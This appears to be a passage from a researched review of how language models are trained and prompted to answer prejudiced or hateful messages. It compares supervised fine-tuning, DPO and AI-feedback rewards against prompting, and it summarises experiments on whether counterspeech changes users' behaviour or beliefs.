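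The pattern also depends on the model. With mT5-large, an older multilingual model, average toxicity fell by 14 to 15 points whichever language the researchers used. When Aya Expanse completed neutral sentences, training in any of the seven languages raised toxicity, from 1.2 points (Spanish) to 13.2 points (Chinese). The fine-tuning may have damaged the model more generally.

The models were completing sentences rather than answering prejudiced users. Preference optimisation, which other researchers have applied in English and tested in other languages, may also transfer differently. Even so, a developer cannot assume that a model that behaves well in English will behave well in Hindi.

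### When the user calls discrimination a tradition

Suppose a landlord in India asks for an advert that accepts tenants only from the landlord's own caste, and explains that the community has always done this. A relativist reply would supply the advert. A model might also give in for a more respectable reason, because multicultural framing asks it to take customs seriously. But the people whom the custom shuts out belong to the same culture and have their own view of it. The reply could include them:

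> I can explain where the custom comes from, but I won't write an advert that turns people away because of their caste. People from the excluded castes are part of your culture too, and many have campaigned against the custom. If you tell me what worries you about new tenants, I can draft terms that apply to everyone.

This accepts that the tradition exists without treating its age as a justification. A request for vegetarian tenants would be harder. It may follow from a religious rule about a shared kitchen, or it may be a polite way to keep out Muslims and people from lower castes. The model can ask whether the landlord shares the kitchen and, if so, write a rule about cooking there instead of one about who may apply.

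### When members of the group disagree

A reply that begins "Immigrants feel that..." generalises about immigrants much as the user did. Immigrants in the landlord's town may come from dozens of countries, and some may share the user's suspicion of later arrivals.

Members of the same group can disagree about multicultural framing. *Person-Message Fit* (Kirby and Kaiser, 2020) reports five studies in which 1,316 African Americans imagined an interview at a company with either a multicultural or a colour-blind approach to diversity. The benefits of each approach depended on how strongly participants identified with their racial group. A reply that emphasises a user's or tenant's background may therefore please some members of the group and put off others.

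A model can avoid speaking for everyone by attributing each view to someone who holds it, such as a tenants' association, a resident quoted in the local paper or a stated share of survey respondents. Without such a source, it should say only that some families may hold the view, as the sentence in the first table does.

The user may also cite a source: "My neighbour is an immigrant and he agrees with me." The reply can accept that the neighbour thinks this, but his opinion does not make the exclusion fair to the other families.

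## How are models trained to write these replies, and does training beat instructions?

A developer can instruct a model to write replies like the landlord one, or train it on examples until it writes them without being told to. Specialised training beat prompting in studies from 2022 and 2024 but did worse than prompting in two studies from 2026. The experiments used different example replies, models and judges, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

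### Who writes the example replies

Most training sets for counterspeech pair a hateful message with a reply, and a model trained on them learns the writers' habits as well as their arguments. MT-CONAN (also called MultiCONAN), which includes replies by NGO workers, mostly contains short rebuttals. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* that these replies argue with the message without addressing its author. A model trained on them may learn to dispute the claim that immigrants are criminals, but not to ask the landlord user what happened.

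Crowdworkers follow written guidelines, so a developer who wants replies with questions and empathy can ask for them there. It costs less to have models write the replies and people review them, as in the Chinese dataset PANDA, but the reviewers start from whatever the models produced.

Models are also trained on replies that forum users wrote in ordinary conversation. Cima and colleagues collected several thousand pairs of comments and replies from political forums on Reddit. About 19 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.5 for toxicity, against 5 per cent in MultiCONAN and 1.5 per cent in a set of replies that people wrote to intervene in hateful Reddit conversations. A model trained on forum replies learns how forum users talk, including how they insult each other.

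### ProsocialDialog and its rules of thumb

*PROSOCIALDIALOG* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first large set of multi-turn conversations in which one speaker says something harmful and the other answers constructively. Chatbots at the time tended to agree with such remarks or change the subject.

GPT-3 played the harmful speaker, so people didn't have to write abuse. The researchers took short texts about wrongdoing and prejudice from three existing collections, one of which contains stereotypes about minorities. GPT-3 turned each text into an opening remark, a question from the second speaker and an answer from the first. A crowdworker then chose or wrote one or two "rules of thumb", such as "You should look out for others", and based a reply on them. GPT-3 and a worker then alternated, up to a limit of six turns.

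The guidelines resemble the steps of de-escalation: asking before confronting, showing empathy and suggesting a better course of action. Three workers checked each conversation for incoherent turns and harsh feedback. The researchers had 13.9 per cent of the conversations redone after the first check and 3.5 per cent after a second.

For stereotypes, the suggested rule often just put "It's wrong to think" before the prejudice. Such a rule instructs the model to object but includes no counter-context to support the objection.

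Workers also labelled the harmful speaker's turns as casual, needing caution or needing intervention, the last for cases such as a medical emergency in which a person has to step in. Three workers labelled each turn, each giving a reason. To record disagreements, the final five-point scale adds "possibly" and "probably" needs caution. The labels describe what the chatbot should do next, so a conversation about race does not count as unsafe merely because of its subject. The dataset has 58,137 conversations, 331,362 turns, 160,295 different rules and 497,043 labels with reasons.

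Kim and colleagues trained two models on ProsocialDialog. Canary reads a conversation and writes a safety label and rules. Prost writes the reply, and one version of it writes a rule first. The researchers added ordinary conversations to Prost's training data because training on that dataset alone could produce a chatbot that criticises too readily.

They then tested how models answered offensive remarks from Reddit. Classifiers labelled the replies, and the table shows percentages.

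| Model | Disagrees | Agrees | Flagged as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prost, rule first | 38.7 | 4.6 | 19.3 |
| Prost, reply only | 14.8 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| GPT-3 | 11.2 | 18.6 | 41.0 |
| Instruct GPT-3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 2.7 |

Instruct GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, gave neutral replies 90 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues warn that users may take neutrality as approval. When Prost wrote a rule before replying, it disagreed more than twice as often, but the share of its replies that a classifier flagged as offensive tripled. The researchers suspect that the classifier misclassified sentences rejecting a prejudice as expressing it. Other classifiers also wrongly flag counterspeech.

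Human judges compared Prost with Instruct GPT-3 on 400 conversations from ProsocialDialog's test set. They preferred Prost overall in 59 per cent and Instruct GPT-3 in 20 per cent, with the rest tied. Prost had an advantage because it had been trained on conversations of the same kind.

In another experiment, the researchers put Canary's rules into GPT-3's prompt instead of retraining it. Judges preferred the resulting replies two to three times as often as replies without rules, and GPT-3 with the rules did about as well overall as Instruct GPT-3. A developer can also edit a rule in a prompt much more easily than one trained into the weights. This is useful because the rules reflect the workers who wrote them, almost all of whom were from the United States and most of whom were white and liberal-leaning.

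### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example replies. Let *x* be the user's message and *y* the example reply, made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. The training program calculates a loss, a number that measures how poorly the model predicts the example:

loss = −Σ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)

Here π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) is the probability the model gives to token *t*, given the message and the earlier tokens of the reply. The sum covers every token, and log is the natural logarithm. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which raises the probability of the example's tokens.

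Suppose the example answer to the landlord message continues with "Has something happened recently?" and the model gives the token "Has" a probability of 0.02. That token adds 3.9 to the loss. If training raises its probability to 0.2, it adds 1.6. Other continuations, such as an apology or an angry agreement, become less likely because the probabilities must add up to 1.

The method gives a stock phrase the same weight as the sentence that refuses to exclude families. It also doesn't show the model what to avoid. If the examples are short, blunt or wrong, the model learns to write the same way.

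Many researchers reduce the cost of fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which makes it possible on cheap rented hardware. They freeze a large table of weights, *W*, train two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*, and add their product to get *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* with a rank of 16 together contain 131,072.

### Preference optimisation

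Preference optimisation adds examples of what to avoid. Each training item contains a message, a preferred reply and a rejected one. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) uses the following loss:

−log σ(β[log(π(*y_w*|*x*)/π_ref(*y_w*|*x*)) − log(π(*y_l*|*x*)/π_ref(*y_l*|*x*))])

- *x* is the user's message.
- *y_w* is the preferred reply (the "winner") and *y_l* the rejected one (the "loser").
- π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole reply *y*.
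- π_ref(*y*|*x*) is the probability from a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training.
- β is a positive number that the developer chooses. A higher value keeps the model closer to the reference.
- σ is the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Each log ratio measures how far training has moved a reply's probability. At the start the two models are identical, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training raises the preferred reply's log ratio to 2 and lowers the rejected reply's to −1, the preferred reply becomes about 7.4 times as likely as before and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss falls to −log 0.574, or about 0.55.

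The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. Values of −1 for the preferred reply and −4 for the other would give the same loss as any other pair with the same difference, even though the preferred reply would have become less likely. A developer therefore has to read the trained model's replies as well as monitor the loss.

What the model learns depends largely on which reply is rejected. If the landlord example pairs the neutralising reply with a crude attack on immigrants, the model can satisfy the preference just by avoiding crude attacks, which a bare refusal also does. Pairing it with a bare refusal, or with the courteous post about "established local families", would teach distinctions that are easier to miss.

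### Preference training in four languages

Wadhwa, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Northeastern Uni at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, used DPO for a competition to answer hateful messages in English, Basque, Italian and Spanish. Each message came with five sentences of background knowledge. The team fine-tuned the base Llama 3 model and a version Meta had already trained to follow instructions on the example replies, then continued training with DPO. They submitted the base version because the other had started to get worse.

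The table gives a score from the judge model JudgeLM, then a percentage score for word overlap with the example replies. Higher is better for both.

| Language | Fine-tuned base model | Fine-tuned instruction model | Base model with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 965.5 / 48.3 | 990.0 / 51.6 | 1191.0 / 51.8 |
| Basque | 1107.5 / 25.6 | 1158.0 / 27.6 | 1145.0 / 30.9 |
| Italian | 830.0 / 42.6 | 905.5 / 45.4 | 1004.0 / 47.5 |
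| Spanish | 894.5 / 45.6 | 845.0 / 46.7 | 873.0 / 45.3 |

In Wadhwa and colleagues' results, the DPO model lost to the fine-tuned base model on both measures in Spanish, and to the fine-tuned instruction model on JudgeLM's score in Basque. This contradicts their conclusion that it won on all measures. It did clearly improve on the base model in English and Italian. Its replies were between a fifth and two-fifths longer than the base model's, which may have raised the judge's scores.

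The researchers report that they trained only in English, in which case the Italian result would suggest transfer between languages. But they describe a training set of about 1,500 lines, while English had just 396 training examples, and their published prompt for creating rejected replies refers to Basque data. The training data may therefore have included the other languages.

The rejected replies were also a poor choice for teaching a model what makes a good reply. The researchers wanted examples of weak counterspeech, but they told GPT-4o to write sentences that "support the Hate Speech". The pairs therefore contrast opposing a prejudice with endorsing it, rather than a good answer with a mediocre one.

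Some of the published examples show DPO improving the replies. One message called Black Britons inferior, and its background sentences included irrelevant remarks about nurses carrying colour swatches and about red lipstick. The fine-tuned model copied both remarks into its reply, while the DPO model left them out and wrote that nobody should get a job because of their colour or origin.

In another example, a message blamed all Muslims for ISIS, and the DPO model replied that "the majority of ISIS are not Muslims". Wadhwa and colleagues prefer this to the fine-tuned model's reply, which said that violence by a small minority does not make all Muslims guilty. The fine-tuned model's reply was better because it rejected the generalisation without making a factual claim that the user could easily dispute.

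### Rewards from other models

A developer can also have classifiers score the model's replies and train it to score higher, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* (Hengle, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) presents CoARL, a system trained this way.

The training set has 13,952 replies to 3,488 hateful statements. Each statement has four replies with different intents: to inform, to respond positively, to ask a question and to denounce. The researchers removed a fifth intent, humour, because it often produced vague or offensive replies. The instruction includes the intent label, so a user can choose a question for one message and a denunciation for another.

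CoARL learns in three phases. It first learns to explain hateful statements, including whom they target, what they imply and how readers may react. It then learns to write replies with a given intent, using LoRA to keep what it learned in the first phase. In the third phase, three classifiers score its replies, and the average is the reward:

reward = ⅓[(1 − *PC*)/2 + *AQ* + (1 − *T*)]

*PC* runs from −1 for a reply that opposes the hateful statement to +1 for one that supports it. *AQ* is the quality of the argument and *T* is toxicity, both from 0 to 1. A rebuttal with *PC* = −0.8, *AQ* = 0.8 and *T* = 0.1 would receive a reward of 0.87. A bare refusal might have *PC* = 0, *AQ* = 0.3 and *T* = 0, for a reward of 0.6. The refusal would rank higher on toxicity alone, so the other two terms correct a bias that affects many tests. A further penalty discourages the model from moving too far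 from its second-phase version.

The reward does not measure truth, calmness or help with the user's problem, so a confident but false reply with a good argumentative structure could score well. Other developers combine safety with helpfulness in their rewards.

Thirty-five evaluators with backgrounds in language technology or social science compared the replies. The table shows how often they preferred CoARL to a version of it without reinforcement learning, and to GPT-3.5 prompted with examples.

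| Quality | Against the version without reinforcement learning | Against GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes sense without further context | 74% | 58% |
| Grammar, coherence and fluency | 60% | 56% |
| Addresses the content of the message | 72% | 59% |
| Makes a convincing argument | 81% | 62% |
| Fits the requested intent | 68% | 74% |

The automatic scores changed much less. Reinforcement learning reduced average toxicity from 0.101 to 0.067 and raised argument quality only from 0.815 to 0.824. GPT-3.5 scored better on both toxicity (0.043) and argument quality (0.914), even though the evaluators found CoARL's arguments more convincing. The evaluators' preference is stronger evidence than the automatic scores, because CoARL's reward used scores of the same kind. This preference shows that specialised training could beat a prompted commercial model in 2024, but OpenAI has since released far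 stronger models than GPT-3.5.

### When fine-tuning made replies worse

Cima and colleagues compared training and prompting in much more detail. They told an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA2-13B to act as a Reddit moderator and respectfully counteract 128 toxic comments from five forums about US politics. Most of the comments were obscene or insulting, so the study is about toxicity in general more than discriminatory speech.

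The researchers tried 36 set-ups. Some added training on MultiCONAN, on the human-written interventions or on ordinary Reddit replies. Some added information to the prompt, such as the preceding messages in the thread, ten of the user's past comments or a summary of the user's style and interests.

Crowdworkers rated seven of these set-ups. One group of 2,444 people saw only the comment and the reply. A second group of 2,353 also saw the forum's name, the previous message and a summary of the user. Both groups scored replies from 1 to 5 for relevance, suitability as counterspeech, truthfulness and whether AI seemed to have written them. They also judged whether the reply would persuade the commenter to return civilly and whether it would make the wider conversation civil again.

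The table describes all 128 replies from each set-up. "Unframed" replies contain none of the signs of moderation that the researchers looked for.

| Training | Added to the prompt | Unframed | Toxic | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 56 |
| None | Thread | 0% | 0% | 59 |
| None | Thread and past comments | 0% | 0% | 74 |
| MultiCONAN and Reddit | Nothing | 80.5% | 13.3% | 19 |
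| Interventions | Past comments | 35.9% | 5.5% | 12 |
| MultiCONAN and interventions | Past comments | 65.6% | 3.1% | 14 |
| MultiCONAN and Reddit | Thread and past comments | 90.6% | 8.6% | 17 |

Both groups rated the four fine-tuned set-ups below the plain prompt on almost everything except sounding human. Adding context to the prompt had smaller and less consistent benefits. The first group rated replies that used both the thread and past comments significantly higher than those from the plain prompt for suitability and for persuading the commenter. The second group rated only replies that used the thread alone as significantly more persuasive to the commenter, though it found replies that used past comments better suited to the context.

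Individual ratings were very unreliable. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.004, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With thousands of participants, average scores can still show a difference between set-ups, but one person's score for a reply barely helps predict another's. The raters were also predicting how someone else would react.

The winning replies were not especially good conversation. One answered a commenter who had written "Forgot about that idiot haha" with "Hi there!" and a request not to insult the people of Saskatchewan. About 90 per cent of the replies from the model without extra training contained a stock moderation phrase. Raters may have rewarded these replies for sounding like a moderator, but the commenter might have found that tone irritating.

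### What the fine-tuned replies had lost

Cima and colleagues called a reply unframed if it did not open with an instruction, explicitly appeal to a norm or directly tell the reader what to do. They estimated that training on MultiCONAN multiplied the odds of an unframed reply by 7.3, and that training on Reddit data multiplied them by a further 2.1. The odds are the probability that a reply is unframed divided by the probability that it is not.

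An unframed reply can still challenge a prejudice. MultiCONAN's rebuttals do so without addressing the author, and even the landlord reply might count as unframed, because it refuses, asks a question and offers help without telling the user how to behave. The measure is therefore better for detecting changes in style than for identifying failures.

But some replies failed by any standard. One said, "I'm sorry but I don't see how your statement is hateful." Another talked about killing people before they could grow up to vote for Democrats. Adding Reddit data to MultiCONAN training multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7. No set-up used Reddit data alone. The share of toxic replies was 0.8 per cent with MultiCONAN alone and 13.3 per cent with both.

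For each set-up, the researchers showed raters the 20 replies closest to its average on the automatic measures. None of those crossed the toxicity threshold, so the raters never saw the worst replies, and their ratings probably understate the damage.

Fine-tuning also shortened the replies from an average of 73 tokens to 17 across all set-ups. The share that appealed to a norm fell from 96 to 20 per cent, and many replies became ordinary remarks in a political argument. The shorter length alone is not a fault, since the NGO workers' replies in an earlier comparison averaged only 25 words.

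The researchers considered three explanations. The best fit is that the model learned the style of its training examples, which were rebuttals and forum chatter instead of moderation. Too much information in the prompt is a weaker explanation, because two set-ups with identical prompts gave very different results. Of 128 comments, 116 received an unframed reply only from the fine-tuned model, and none received one only from the other model. The model also doesn't seem to have copied the abusive style of the user's past comments. Among the set-ups with Reddit training, toxic replies were less common when the prompt included those comments (7.6 per cent) than when it did not (9.9 per cent).

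In Cima and colleagues' experiment, training the model on datasets of general rebuttals and forum talk damaged its replies, while putting a particular thread and a particular person's comments in the prompt did little harm and sometimes helped. They conclude that it is safer to supply context when the model is used than to train it into the weights. The results don't support so broad a conclusion, because no set-up compared the same information in the prompt and in the weights.

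*Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same experiment in a December 2024 version. It used the same 128 comments and groups of crowdworkers, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The earlier paper emphasised that contextualised replies could significantly outperform generic ones "without compromising other characteristics". The 2026 version gives more weight to the many set-ups that did no better or did worse, and adds the analysis of what went wrong.

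Both versions also conclude that automatic measures are a bad guide. The researchers had ranked all 36 set-ups by measures such as word overlap, readability and toxicity. The fine-tuned set-up with 90.6 per cent unframed replies ranked among the best, while the two prompted set-ups that people liked most were at the bottom of their categories.

### Toxicity after harmless training

The Reddit data contained toxic replies, so a toxic result is unsurprising, but harmless data can have a similar effect. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, fine-tuned six small models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary tasks such as answering questions and summarising text. They then gave each model 2,400 prompts, including 1,000 highly toxic ones. Their classifier detects abuse based on characteristics such as ethnicity, religion and gender, which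 is close to discriminatory speech.

The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs. Microsoft had not released the original versions of the Phi models.

| Model | Original model | After the developer's training | After further training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5 | 6.6 |
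| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9 | 6.4 |

The developers' own training reduced toxicity in all four models with a published original version. Training on Dolly then undid most or all of the improvement in three of them, and Gemma-2B became more toxic than it started. Llama-2-7B showed no credible change.

Versions that volunteers had published online were just as hard to predict. One "uncensored" version of Llama-2-7B produced toxic text 10 per cent of the time, while a version of Gemma-2-2B with a similar purpose did so 0.8 per cent of the time. A developer who fine-tunes a model on polite replies therefore needs to repeat the toxicity tests afterwards, even if every training example is harmless.

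### Small models with and without fine-tuning

*Counterspeech Generation using Small Language Models* (Muhammad, Frenda and Abercrombie, 2026) compared prompting and fine-tuning on six models with 135 million to 3 billion weights. The fine-tuning used 9,378 pairs from MT-CONAN and related datasets. The paper's composite score combines low toxicity with variety, novelty and similarity to example replies.

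| Method | Average toxicity | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.046 | 3.036 |
| Instruction and one example | 0.052 | 3.293 |
| Instruction and 20 examples | 0.075 | 2.894 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.098 | 2.512 |

Fine-tuning ranked last, but the test was not very fair. The researchers trained the models on the data only once because storage was limited, and compressed them to run on a laptop. Some of the extra toxicity may also have been flagged wrongly, although Muhammad and colleagues found that some of the fine-tuned models' replies sounded hostile.

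The ranking of the prompting methods is less certain, because the instruction without examples came first when the researchers removed the two measures of similarity to example replies.

Human raters saw only replies that the models wrote with one example in the prompt, so they could not judge whether fine-tuning was worse. Model size made a large difference. Raters judged 81 per cent of replies from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to be relevant and specific, compared with 16 per cent from the smallest model. Of the smallest model's replies, 37 per cent supported the hate speech they were meant to answer.

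Training does better when a task has a more definite answer. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3, an open model with 4 billion weights, on about 650,000 examples from 36 hate speech datasets. The fine-tuned model averaged 70.3 out of 100 on 17 test tasks, compared with 50.4 for the same model with instructions alone. When they left a test's own dataset out of the training data, the average fell to 56.4. Much of the gain therefore came from learning how each dataset's annotators applied their labels.

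The tests covered classifying posts, finding toxic passages and rewriting toxic text. The model was trained partly on counterspeech, but no test measured the quality of the counterspeech it wrote, so the result does not contradict the studies in which prompting worked better than training. A developer might reasonably train one model to recognise hateful messages and use instructions to guide another model's replies.

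### How far the results apply to current models

The LLaMA2-13B that did best with a prompt had already learned to follow instructions through training, and the prompt beat only a further round of training on small, narrow datasets. The same is true of Piot and Parapar's test of Mistral, where a stop instruction beat fine-tuning. Describing these experiments as "training against instructions" is therefore slightly misleading.

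Larger and newer models usually follow detailed instructions better than LLaMA2-13B, so prompting may have an even greater advantage today. Cima and colleagues repeated their experiment with the newer Qwen3-8B, but scored it only with the automatic measures that had not matched people's judgements. Results for models with fewer than a billion weights are even less informative, because these models sometimes fail to follow the task. In Edman and colleagues' experiment, the 4-billion-weight model scored 70.3 after training, while a 0.6-billion-weight version with the same training scored 29.4, partly because it often failed to answer in the required form.

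The exact effects on toxicity are unlikely to carry over either, because a large company can train on far more examples, mix in harmless requests and test the model repeatedly. But supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the example replies at any scale, so a new model trained on one-line rebuttals would still learn to write them.

Instructions also seem to help current models that have had extensive safety training. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 did better with safety guidance in its system prompt than with no system prompt. For a developer with a capable model, describing the landlord reply in the system prompt is a sensible first step. If the model still gives a bare refusal or writes the courteous post, the developer can use those responses as the rejected replies in a preference dataset.

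## Do these replies change what people believe or do?

Crowdworkers who rate contextualised counterspeech have to guess how its recipient would react, but other researchers have measured reactions directly. Some replied publicly to hateful posts and tracked what their writers did next. Others asked people about their beliefs before and after a conversation with a language model.

A reply can affect the speaker's beliefs, the speaker's behaviour, the welfare of the people accused and, if the exchange is public, what bystanders think of the accusation. It can change one of these without changing the others. The landlord user might stop believing that immigrant families made the town unsafe, or might keep the belief but decide not to publish the post. Experiments on public replies mostly measure behaviour, and experiments on private conversations mostly measure stated beliefs, so their results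 are hard to compare.

### Public replies to hateful tweets

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, compared three kinds of reply to xenophobic or racist tweets. The researchers replied publicly from neutral-looking accounts within 24 hours of a tweet. They told some users that such language hurts the group it attacks, warned others that friends and family could see the tweet, and sent others a funny animal picture asking them to stop tweeting. The final sample of 1,350 users had 259 in the empathy group, 269 in the warning group, 284 in the humour group and 538 in a control group that received no reply.

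Users in the empathy group were 8.4 percentage points more likely than the control group to delete the tweet. They also sent 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets on average over the next four weeks. Warnings and humour had no significant effect.

The empathy results are weaker than they first appear. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the replies had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. After correction for testing several outcomes, the p-values were 0.053 for deletion and 0.112 for later xenophobic tweets. A joint test across four outcomes was significant, however (p = 0.017). But users in the empathy group also sent about 92 fewer tweets of any kind, and the xenophobic share of their tweets did not change significantly, so the replies may simply have made them tweet less.

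*Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment by the same research group, run on 2,102 users in the winter of 2021–22. It tested three messages about the target's viewpoint. One asked the writer to imagine being a member of the targeted group, and one asked them to remember being attacked online themselves. In the third, the sender said that a friend or colleague from the targeted group had received similar tweets and found them hurtful. A language model has no such friend, so it could use the third message honestly only by quoting a real person.

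In the control group, 5.1 per cent of users deleted their tweet, compared with 8.7 per cent of those who received any of the three messages (corrected p = 0.012). Of those who received a fourth message, which only expressed disapproval, 6.6 per cent deleted their tweet, which was not a significant increase. None of the messages significantly reduced later xenophobic tweets. Users sent 418 answers to the researchers' accounts, of which 13 were apologetic and 180 repeated the hostility or attacked the account. Some users may have deleted their tweet because they were embarrassed rather than persuaded, and Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit either explanation.

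"Empathy" in these experiments means empathy for the people under attack. Neither experiment tested directing empathy at the angry user, as de-escalation does.

### Replies written by Llama 3

Both experiments used scripted replies. Bär and colleagues tested whether a language model could do better by tailoring each reply to the post. Their experiment on 2,664 users of X (formerly Twitter) was preregistered, meaning that they published their plan before collecting data.

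Between June 7 and July 26, 2024, the researchers randomly assigned users who had posted hateful content to one of five groups. Two groups received a generic message, either appealing to empathy or warning of consequences, chosen at random from five similar versions. Two other groups received a 30-to-40-word reply from Llama 3 that used one of the same strategies but referred to the user's own post. The control group received nothing. The accounts that sent the messages had English names suitable for any gender and looked like ordinary people's, with occasional posts about things like sunsets.

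The researchers tracked three outcomes for two weeks: whether the user deleted the original post, how many of the user's later posts a classifier labelled hateful, and how much the posts' average toxicity score from Perspective API changed from the two weeks before.

| Group | Deleted the post | Hateful posts afterwards | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
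| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Tailored warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

These are simple averages. The researchers' main analysis adjusted for differences between users, such as their number of followers and how hateful their earlier posts were. It produced four results with p-values below 0.05:

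- Users who received a generic warning posted 1.03 fewer hateful posts than the control group (p = 0.022), a reduction of about 11 per cent.
- Tailored empathy made users 2.89 percentage points less likely than the control group to delete the original post (p = 0.0345).
- Tailored empathy raised toxicity by 2.80 points relative to generic empathy (p = 0.048).
- Users who received a tailored warning posted 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received a generic one (p = 0.032).

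Toxicity did not differ significantly from the control group in any condition.

### Is "backfire" the right word?

Bär and colleagues conclude that replies written by a language model may make matters worse. But two of the three unfavourable results only compare tailored replies with generic ones. Users who received a tailored warning went on to write an average of 9.16 hateful posts, compared with 9.07 in the control group, so the warning seems to have had no effect rather than a harmful one.

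Only the deletion result suggests that a tailored reply was worse than no reply. If the five groups were about equal in size, roughly 20 users deleted their post after tailored empathy, compared with 38 in the control group. Generic empathy lowered deletion by almost as much (2.62 points, p = 0.055), so if the effect is real, the appeal to empathy is a likelier cause than Llama 3's tailoring. The paper's discussion describes both reductions as significant, although the one for generic empathy narrowly misses the threshold.

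The researchers ran 18 tests. They compared four kinds of reply with the control group on three outcomes, and compared tailored with generic replies for two strategies on the same outcomes. If no reply had any effect, about one test would be expected to give p < 0.05 by chance. Four did, which hints that some of the differences are real, but the tests share users and outcomes, so they are not independent evidence.

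The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold would be 0.05/18, or about 0.003. The smallest p-value was 0.022, so none of the four results would remain significant, including the favourable one for generic warnings. Bär and colleagues report no such correction. In a further analysis that allowed paying subscribers to X to react differently from other users, the difference between the two warnings was no longer significant (p = 0.107). The experiment is good evidence that tailoring did not help, but weak evidence that it did harm.

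Appeals to empathy seemed to increase deletion in the two earlier experiments but reduce it in 2024, which is harder to explain. Bär and colleagues suggest that the platform had become more hostile, so users faced fewer repercussions for hateful posts. They also suggest that users recognised the tailored replies as machine-written and felt deceived, but they did not ask users whether they had noticed. This second explanation cannot account for the similar fall in deletion after generic appeals to empathy, because people wrote those replies.

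### Effects on bystanders

Counterspeech may affect onlookers more than the person it answers. In the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues, xenophobic tweets averaged 1.98 likes in the control group and 0.91 when answered with one of the three viewpoint messages. Deleted tweets counted as having no likes, but the extra deletions were too few to explain the difference unless users mostly deleted their most popular tweets. The p-value was 0.040 before correction and 0.080 after, so this result is also uncertain.

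In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied bystanders' opinions in a simulation. They used the Chinese app WeChat to recruit 52 people aged 18 to 27 who followed sensitive topics online and did not endorse hate speech, but usually stayed silent. Each participant chose eight questions on an imitation of the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Under each question, they read neutral answers, then a hateful answer, then a reply from Civilbot, a moderation bot labelled as belonging to the platform.

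GPT-5 wrote Civilbot's replies in eight styles. Each reply was a question or a statement, had a positive or negative tone, and appealed to reason or emotion. Every participant saw all eight styles.

On five-point scales, participants rated the replies an average of 3.33 for credibility but only 2.84 for the strength of their reasons. They rated appeals to reason above appeals to emotion, and some found it hollow for a machine to say that it stood with a group. Their confidence in answering hate speech and their willingness to join in rose only slightly, and no feature of the replies significantly affected either.

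The interviews help explain why the average effect was so small. A good reply encouraged some participants to speak up, but others felt that Civilbot had already spoken up for them. A poor reply discouraged some participants and provoked others into correcting it. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the hateful answer alone. Their participants also already opposed hate speech, so the study cannot show whether a bot changes the minds of undecided readers.

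Observational evidence covers far more people. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analyses more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years from 2015. Hate and toxicity were lowest after straightforward opinions without insults, even when those opinions contained no facts. The researchers matched similar cases to make the comparison fairer, but calm replies may still be more common in discussions that would have stayed calm anyway.

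### Longer conversations about conspiracy theories

Private conversations have produced larger changes, although in stated beliefs rather than behaviour. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in a three-round conversation that lasted 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the model about something else. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

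Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, 27 per cent of the people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The effect had not faded significantly after two months. It was smaller, at about 6 points, for people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world.

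Costello and Pennycook tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 participants and traced the change to counterevidence. The conversation still worked when the model supplied facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when the model argued without giving any counterevidence.

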